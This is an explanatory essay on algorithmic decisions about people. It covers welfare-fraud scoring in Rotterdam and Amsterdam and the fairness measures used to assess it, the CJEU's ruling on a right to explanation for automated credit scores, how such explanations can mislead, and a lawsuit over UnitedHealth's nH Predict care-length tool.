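Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks had found irregularities, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of recipients. If "50% more accurate" means that the model found irregularities one and a half times as often, 1,000 investigations would turn up about 315 cases instead of 210. The other 685 people would go through an investigation that found no irregularities. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the accuracy curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since finding 105 extra cases is useful to a city, but the improvement is small for a model that uses 315 variables.

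The 21% is also not the share of welfare money lost to fraud. Some national audit offices estimate that share at between 0.2% and 0.4% of benefit spending, while consulting firms, which often sell the algorithms, estimate it at around 5%.

### Whether Rotterdam looked for bias

The published accounts seem to conflict on whether Rotterdam tested its model for bias. Lighthouse Reports writes in its later report on Amsterdam that Rotterdam never ran code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In its report on Rotterdam, it relays the city's statement that it suspended the model after internal assessments uncovered bias it could not eliminate.

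The model's code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth of scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam did find bias through other internal assessments, and it changed its selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021.

The city's own auditors had warned it that year. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") found that a stand-in variable such as low literacy could bias the results, and that the city had taken too few precautions. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

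Members of parliament then asked the government about the findings. The government's reply, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), repeated the city's assurance that an internal audit had found its precautions against bias well considered. The city said the model used no protected characteristics, such as nationality, but it used sex and marital status, which Dutch equal-treatment law protects. Parliament was relying on the city's account, although anyone with the list of variables could have found this error.

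### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications. Caseworkers normally decided which applications looked suspicious enough to send to investigators, and in more than half of those investigations the city found nothing wrong. Officials hoped that a model would flag fewer people, and more accurately. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

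They chose an explainable boosting machine. It also adds up numbers from many small trees, but each tree asks about only one feature (some versions allow pairs). The software can therefore merge all the trees about assets into a single curve, which shows how much any amount of assets adds to the sum or takes away from it:

sum = start + f₁(assets) + f₂(earlier benefits) + … + f₁₅(last feature)

Smart Check used 15 features and flagged any application with a score above 0.56. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.10, an applicant's assets add 0.20, her earlier benefits add 0.25, and the other thirteen features subtract a total of 0.05. The sum is 0.30, which gives a score of 0.57, so the system flags her. Without the 0.25 for earlier benefits, her score would be 0.51 and the system would not flag her. A caseworker can quickly see this and tell her which fact made the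 difference. Finding out anything similar about Rotterdam's system took an experiment.

The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Because the model is readable, people can see how a fact about an applicant affects the score, but they can't tell from it whether the investigators behind the labels had been fair.

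The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte were among those who approved the plan, but the Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, objected. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that running an algorithm over all of them was therefore disproportionate.

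### Four ways to measure unfairness

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results can be counted in at least four ways, and Lighthouse Reports published the figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

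| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Flags that were wrong | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

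Non-Dutch applicants come off worse on three of these measures. On the share of flags that were wrong, Dutch applicants do.

The table also reveals how many applications in each group were worth investigating. Among Dutch applicants, the 13.70% whom the model wrongly flagged were 25.86% of those not worth investigating, so that group made up 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, of the total. The other 47% were worth investigating. The same sum for non-Dutch applicants gives 60%. (These rates describe the cases in the test. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7%.)

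Per 1,000 applicants, rounded, the results were:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 261 | 243 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 393 | 226 |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. It rejected equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of harm. The city's choice is defensible, but it made the original model look less biased than the false positive rate did, which counts only people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, and 1.7 times as likely by the false positive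 rate. Even if the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to exactly 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for them and 26% for Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the test had done nothing to warrant an investigation.

### Which measures cannot all be equal

The best-known proof that such measures conflict came out of an American dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind it answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an equation that holds for any group and any threshold:

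FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the underlying rate, here the share of the group worth investigating. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that were right. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of cases worth investigating that the model missed. For Dutch applicants, p is 0.47, PPV is 0.604 and FNR is 0.556, which gives the FPR of 26% in the table.

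Suppose that flags are equally reliable in two groups, so that PPV is the same, but p differs. If FNR is also the same, FPR must differ. A model that sometimes flags people wrongly can therefore have any two of PPV, FPR and FNR equal across groups whose underlying rates differ, but not all three.

Lighthouse Reports goes further, writing that reducing bias in the false positive rate "will invariably result in greater bias" in the share of flags that are wrong, the share of applicants flagged, or both. Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample. If the city had kept its flags for Dutch applicants but chosen 26% of non-Dutch applicants by lottery, about 40% of the lottery's flags would have been wrong, because 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. That is almost the same share as for Dutch applicants. The false positive rate would have been 26%, the same as for Dutch applicants.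 The gap in the share of applicants flagged would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to 9, and the gap in the share wrongly flagged would have narrowed slightly.

All four gaps in the table would shrink. But the table leaves out the share of cases worth investigating that are missed, and the gap on that measure would be wide. The lottery would miss 74% of the non-Dutch cases, while the model misses 56% of the Dutch ones. No city should run a lottery for one nationality only, but the example shows that the theorem is less restrictive than Lighthouse Reports' phrase "whack a mole" suggests. A city can narrow several gaps at once if it is willing to catch fewer cases or finds a better model.

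### Reweighting, and the live pilot

By the city's own measure, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct the nationality gap by reweighting the training data, so that records no longer counted equally in the average loss that training reduces. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link in the data between being worth investigating and features more common among non-Western applicants.

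It worked on that measure and those data, almost eliminating the gap in the share wrongly flagged. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

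The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the system in a public register of government algorithms. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Both biases had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding cases worth investigating.

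Investigations probably rose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have helped. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about one pilot in six.

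The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications separately. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a person reviewed each one alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. In the register's account, which falls between these two, an investigator checked every application the model flagged, and other staff could refer applications it had passed. Without a separate human decision on every application, the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have assessed the same applicants better or worse than the model did.

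The project's manager wanted another twelve months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project altogether in the autumn of 2024.

### Whether cities should make such predictions

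De Zwart concluded that Amsterdam had done everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend, and had still built something it should never have attempted. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a similar but more cautious argument about systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They call such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show why a system is not harmful, whereas until now campaigners have had to show that it is. They do not call for an outright ban.

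Several of Wang and colleagues' seven objections fit the two cities closely. Training data rarely match the people a model is used on. In Rotterdam, about half of the people in the training data had the fraud label, while random checks found irregularities in 21%. Developers also tend to predict what they can measure instead of what they care about, and Rotterdam's label did not distinguish fraud from misreading a form. Appeals and explanations take up the staff time that automation was meant to save. People's lives may also be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a simple model with two features did almost as well as COMPAS with 137.

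They also argue that a good prediction does not determine how it should be used. Someone who is likely to make a mistake on a welfare application might benefit more from help with the form than from an investigation. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Strictly speaking, Smart Check falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition, which covers predictions of future events. Smart Check assessed applications that people had already submitted, and it learned from investigators' past judgments. Wang and colleagues treat models that copy human judgment as a separate category but not a better one, writing that such models inherit every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency.

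Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when a person decides alone. Investigators can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed, which they can't do with a person's decision. They can also ask which data the developers used and what they told the software to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that hiding a protected trait from a model can make it less fair. If teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race, only a model that knows the students' race can correct for it. Similarly, Amsterdam left nationality out of the 15 features and still found a large nationality gap. It needed applicants' nationalities to measure and reduce that gap.

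To show the potential benefits of algorithms, Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail decisions, which found that an algorithm could in principle allow judges to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. But they insist that developers must keep their data and records and make them available for testing. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Few European welfare agencies come close to meeting this requirement, judging by how many turned Lighthouse Reports away.

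Amsterdam supports much of this argument. The city found biases in its model before the model scored any live applications, and shut the system down a few months after new biases appeared. It had also tested its caseworkers for bias, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So it is possible to test people in the aggregate, although the city did it only because it was building a model. When the pilot ended, the city went back to the caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

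Cities can also choose people to investigate at random, though both sides tend to compare the model only with a caseworker's judgment. Rotterdam used random selection alongside its model. This method gives every recipient the same chance of being investigated, whatever their age, sex or language, and it produces training data free of investigators' hunches. By the estimate above, it would find about 210 irregularities per 1,000 investigations, compared with 315 for Rotterdam's model. A city council could reasonably decide that 105 extra cases do not justify ranking people by age and sex. Equal treatment can still be intrusive, though. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home.

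Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, has since come to think that comparisons between groups receive too much attention. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he points out that a system can treat all groups equally and still treat everyone badly, for example by accusing people of fraud based on faulty records and giving them no way to appeal. None of the four measures in Amsterdam's table would detect such treatment.

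Welfare recipients are more sceptical of AI welfare decisions than other people are. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for instance, eight weeks for a human decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Recipients rejected the AI more often than others did. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The promise of an appeal to a human changed little. A council of people who have never claimed welfare may therefore misjudge what claimants would accept, which is a good reason to give a body like the Participation Council more than an advisory role.

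### Welfare scoring in Europe in 2025 and 2026

Amsterdam has ruled out another attempt for now. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that it would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports in 2023 that it was redesigning its model to be easy to explain and free of any appearance of bias, but it would not share the details. Rotterdam's auditors have since examined the city's algorithms again and were much less critical than in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

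Governments elsewhere have been slower to check or abandon such systems. France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, arguing that the algorithm discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes. In Denmark, the public benefits agency was running many fraud models in 2023. Copenhagen chose to investigate only 13% of the cases that the agency's data unit flagged.

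The law does not forbid fraud scoring outright. In 2020 a Dutch court banned SyRI, a national fraud detection system, because it was too opaque and invaded privacy disproportionately, but the court did not reject fraud algorithms in general. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require governments to register systems it classes as high-risk.

Dutch cities already have their own rules on algorithms, but getting people to follow them is difficult. In December 2025, Utrecht's city auditor reported in *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (Rekenkamer Utrecht, 2025) that staff did not always follow the city's rules on algorithms, so it was not always clear whether they were doing enough to reduce the risks. A month earlier, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) described using open-government law to request every impact assessment and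 bias analysis from ten municipalities. It warned that an algorithm using old records could deny welfare to someone who once had too much money to qualify but no longer does.

Registers have a similar weakness because somebody has to keep them accurate. Amsterdam last edited its entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot. The entry gives the system's status as "out of use" but still lists among the system's advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

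## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: explaining an automated credit score

Amsterdam built Smart Check so that a caseworker could tell an applicant which fact had counted against her, but the system still failed. Most companies that score people explain much less. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. The assessment came from the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK wanted to know how it had reached that result.

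The company told CK little more than that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate, and its decision became final. But the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, found that the company had already done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, exactly what the company had to tell her. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after she had first won.

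### Articles 15 and 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

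Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its preamble, which is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people therefore had no legal right to such an explanation.

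Credit bureaus could also avoid both articles because they calculate scores but leave the decision to refuse a loan to banks, which do not know how the scores are calculated. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, used this defence against a woman whom a lender had turned down. It disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

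The CJEU (2023) rejected the defence in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would not know enough to explain it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which companies can breach even if nobody complains.

The ruling relied on a German court's finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observed, it is this factual finding that makes the score a decision. A score that banks treated as one consideration among several might therefore fall outside Article 22. (The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty of human oversight.)

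### What the company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the older dispute and held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Even if its system is complex, a company must describe concisely and clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used.

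The judges derived this from the right to contest a decision, which people can hardly use without knowing the reasons for the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough for that purpose. A printout of Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would have been complete and accurate, but no welfare recipient could have used it to challenge her score. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

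An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose much more: the data about CK, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With these, CK could have checked whether the explanation was true. The CJEU was more concerned that she should understand the explanation. But it held that she was entitled to see the profile the phone operator had used, and that the company must explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

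Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from saying more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the regulator or the court. The regulator or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part of it, but the person should not be refused all information.

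This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which has an interest in the outcome. It also means that CK may have to accept a judge's word about a calculation she can't see. The CJEU did not decide what she would receive, because that is for the national court (press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission.

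The conditions would be largely the same as today's exceptions, but the change could still affect rulings because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Commission also wants to change what "necessary" means, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. CK could argue today that a phone operator does not need an automated decision for a €10 contract, since an employee could look at her file. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording. Supporters in business regard the new wording as a useful clarification, because a human could in principle make almost any of these decisions, if slowly.

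The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft again referred to a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

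The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Press coverage has focused on AI training and cookies, but the drafts reveal more about how governments view automated decisions. The position could also affect Article 15. The GDPR already allows companies to refuse access requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but the Council's press release does not specify how much easier. A company might well treat a customer's requests as excessive if she keeps asking for an explanation it does not want to give.

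The European Parliament does not expect to adopt its position until February 2027, and it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. The three institutions have yet to settle whether Article 22 will stay a prohibition and whether a decision can be "necessary" when a human could have made it. The present text continues to apply until they agree.

### Two correct explanations of one refusal

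The CJEU suggested explaining a score by describing how a change in the data would have altered the result. Another way is to divide the score among the facts that produced it. An invented example shows how much the two explanations can differ.

A phone company gives applicants a score out of 100 and accepts anyone who scores at least 50. Its model uses three facts: whether the applicant paid a bill late in the past year, whether she has a temporary job, and whether she moved home in the past year.

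| What applies to the applicant | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 80 | Accepted |
| Recent move | 76 | Accepted |
| Temporary job | 72 | Accepted |
| Late payment | 54 | Accepted |
| Late payment, recent move | 52 | Accepted |
| Late payment, temporary job | 48 | Refused |
| Temporary job, recent move | 46 | Refused |
| All three | 42 | Refused |

A temporary job and a recent move each have little effect on the score, but the combination has a large effect, perhaps because customers with both are hard to trace when they stop paying. All three facts apply to Anna, so she scores 42 and the company refuses her.

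A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on the CK case, also recommends them. Anna would have scored 46 if she had not paid late, 48 if she had not moved, and 52 if she had a permanent job. Only the permanent job would have led the company to accept her, so the explanation is that she was refused because her job is temporary.

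Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the credit or blame for a result among the facts behind it. The calculation starts from a reference customer, here one with none of the three facts and a score of 80. It then adds Anna's facts one at a time until the score reaches 42, and records how much each takes off. Because the order affects the amounts, the calculation covers all six possible orders and averages them. The late payment takes off 26 points in the two orders where it comes first, 24 in the two where it comes second, and 4 in the two where it comes last:

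(26 + 26 + 24 + 24 + 4 + 4) / 6 = 18

The same method gives 12 points for the temporary job and 8 for the move. With the 18 points for the late payment, these make up the 38-point difference between 80 and 42. By this explanation, the late payment was the main reason for the refusal.

Both explanations are correct, but Anna would act differently on each. If the company blames the late payment, she may spend months proving that the bank recorded it wrongly and still be turned down again, with a score of 46. If the company mentions only her job, she may never learn that her file contains a late payment, or that the record is false. The CJEU requires that people can tell which of their data a company used, so the counterfactual alone would probably not be enough for Anna.

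The company also has some choice within each method. Suppose it compares Anna with a customer who also has a temporary job but no late payment or recent move, and so scores 72. The late payment now accounts for 14 of the 30 points between them and the recent move for 16, so the move becomes the main reason, even though neither Anna nor the model has changed. For a counterfactual, the company decides which changes count as small, for instance whether finding a permanent job is a smaller step than having stayed at one address.

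### The bouncer problem

Anna cannot see the table. She knows the facts about herself, the company's decision and its explanation, and a dishonest company could easily invent an explanation that fits the other two. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub where the bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because they are wearing white shoes. Someone who is wearing white shoes cannot tell that this is not the real reason.

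A company could do the same automatically. For example, its real model might refuse an applicant because of her nationality. The company could then construct a second model that ignores nationality but still refuses her, and explain that model to her instead. Every statement in the explanation would be true of the second model, and the explanation would fit both her data and the result. Such a model is easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore nationality would refuse her. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect the deception from a single explanation.

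Comparing applicants can expose a misleading explanation. If someone who matches Anna on all three facts but has a different nationality is accepted, those facts can't have been the whole reason for refusing her. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an "incoherent pair" and prove that at least one possible pair exists whenever a model uses a forbidden trait to decide.

Finding a change that alters a credit decision can take many attempts. In one experiment, researchers trained 30 small neural networks on a well-known set of 1,000 German bank customers and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced these features in 50 customers' profiles with those of the other customers. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, but replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

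Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that an outsider would have to test 160 pairs for all four features together, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone, to be 99% confident of finding a pair. These numbers seem too high. By the formula for finding one of LAION's illegal links in a random sample, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, they correspond to 99.9% confidence, and about 106 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. Even 106 pairs is far more than one customer can try, and a company can block anyone who sends it too many applications. Failing to find a pair also does not prove that there is none.

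The argument shows only that companies could deceive people in this way. A company that did so would be taking a legal risk, and an employee might report it. CK's two contradictory scores may have an innocent explanation. For example, the company may have sent her a general profile instead of the one it had prepared for the phone operator. But she could see that something was wrong only because the score she was sent was so good. A mediocre score would have matched the refusal, and she would have had no reason to doubt it.

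The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have helped with this problem by allowing comparisons. Because the list contains other people's data, under the CJEU's ruling the company must first give it to the regulator or the court. Either could look for incoherent pairs on CK's behalf if it has the staff and is willing, though in the SCHUFA case the regulator had rejected the woman's complaint.

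### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Direct evidence is scarce, because researchers have more often measured how people feel about a decision than whether they manage to change it. In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 participants descriptions of loan decisions with and without explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. But the loans were hypothetical, so the experiment could not test whether people would manage to overturn a refusal.

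People can also feel informed when they are not. Malin Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information, may lead people to trust an automated system about as much as real ones do. A company could therefore satisfy its customers with explanations that are useless for an appeal.

There is better evidence that seeing their own data helps people. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports with help from researchers. About 26% found an error that might matter. After they complained, credit bureaus corrected the reports of 21% of all participants, and the scores of 13% changed. About 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper credit. These people needed to see the data behind their scores and have someone help them read it, but they did not need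 to know how the scoring model worked. An explanation of the score is more useful to someone whose data are correct but who thinks the company has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

### What people are owed

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. People need to know the rules so that they can plan their lives, and they need to know what happened so that they can object to mistakes and hold someone to account. For Anna, the counterfactual mostly helps with planning, while the list of facts on her file mostly helps with objections and accountability. This suggests that the choice between them is more than a technical one and that the company should not make it alone.

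John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) worry that such demands may hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, even to those who make them. People justify their actions by citing their aims and beliefs, and nobody expects a loan officer to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give reasons at the same level, and they think regulation that demands an account of their inner workings could be too strict. The CJEU's ruling largely fits this view, since it requires intelligible principles and does not accept a formula alone.

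Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation where algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discuss automated transport in particular. The bouncer problem is a reason to extend their conclusion to credit. Loan officers can lie too, but an officer who invents a different reason for every applicant will eventually contradict herself in front of a colleague. Software can produce a plausible reason for each of a million applicants, none of whom sees the others' letters. It also seems odd to give up the kind of test that Lighthouse Reports ran on Rotterdam's model just because nobody can run it on a loan officer.

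Alex John London (2019), writing about medicine, doubts that explanations should come first. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and that plausible theories about the body have led to harmful treatments. He prefers an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate one that everyone understands, as long as careful tests have established the first system's accuracy.

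Credit scores are harder to test than medicines in one respect, because a company that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have paid. It could find out by accepting some low-scoring applicants at random. Even if 200 of them never paid a bill on a one-year contract at €10 a month, the company would lose €24,000 in fees, a modest price for knowing whether a score works. London's argument gives regulators a good reason to ask for such tests. But a score that is accurate on average can still be wrong about CK, who had received two contradictory scores. A doctor who prescribes aspirin wants the patient to get better, whereas the phone operator loses at most €10 a month by wrongly refusing a customer, so CK has more reason than the operator to look for the mistake.

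## UnitedHealth's care predictions: when a person is supposed to have the last word

European privacy law lets people like CK ask for a human to review an automated decision. Lawmakers and companies often answer worries about algorithms by promising that a person will decide. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, promised its members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, elderly patients and their families say the company let a tool called nH Predict decide instead.

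The patients had Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and under Medicare Advantage the government pays private companies to provide the cover. After a hospital stay, many members need weeks of nursing and physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Their doctors recommend a length of stay, but the insurer decides how many days it will pay for.

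### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation, and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates how long she will need care and when she should go home. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says it also estimates how much function she may regain, how much help she will need at home, and her risk of returning to hospital.

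Suppose an 84-year-old woman has a broken hip, and that of 100 past patients who closely resemble her, half stayed for less than 17 days and half for longer. Seventeen days is a sensible estimate for planning, and her family can use it to decide roughly when to have a handrail fitted. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, it will stop too early for about half of the patients like her, even though the estimate is as good as it could be.

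The lengths of stay in the database may also reflect something other than how much care patients needed. Some patients probably went home because their insurer stopped paying, and a model trained on their records would treat those short stays as normal. Rotterdam's fraud labels had a similar weakness because they recorded what investigators had found rather than what people had done.

### What the plaintiffs allege

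Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his stay in a nursing facility from 1 July to 20 July, then told him that more days were "not medically necessary". The plaintiffs say he had been in physical therapy for two and a half weeks after a month of lying still, and his therapist's notes recorded weakness and paralysis. They also say nobody at the company reviewed those notes before ending the payments. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

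The plaintiffs argue that cases like his follow from how UnitedHealth manages its staff. They allege that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee who gave one patient an extra week would have to send others home early to stay on target.

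They also say the company refuses to show patients their nH Predict reports and issues new denials as soon as patients win their appeals. Glennette Kell, who had metal pins in her leg and could not walk, received a second denial letter the day before an outside reviewer overturned the first. She asked for the name of the doctor who had decided she no longer needed care, and according to the complaint, the company would not give it.

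### What UnitedHealth answers

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the target, the discipline and the repeated denials. It also denies the paragraph describing the six-million-patient database, without specifying which part is wrong. It accepts the dates of Lokken's cover but says the company lacks the knowledge to confirm much of the rest of his story.

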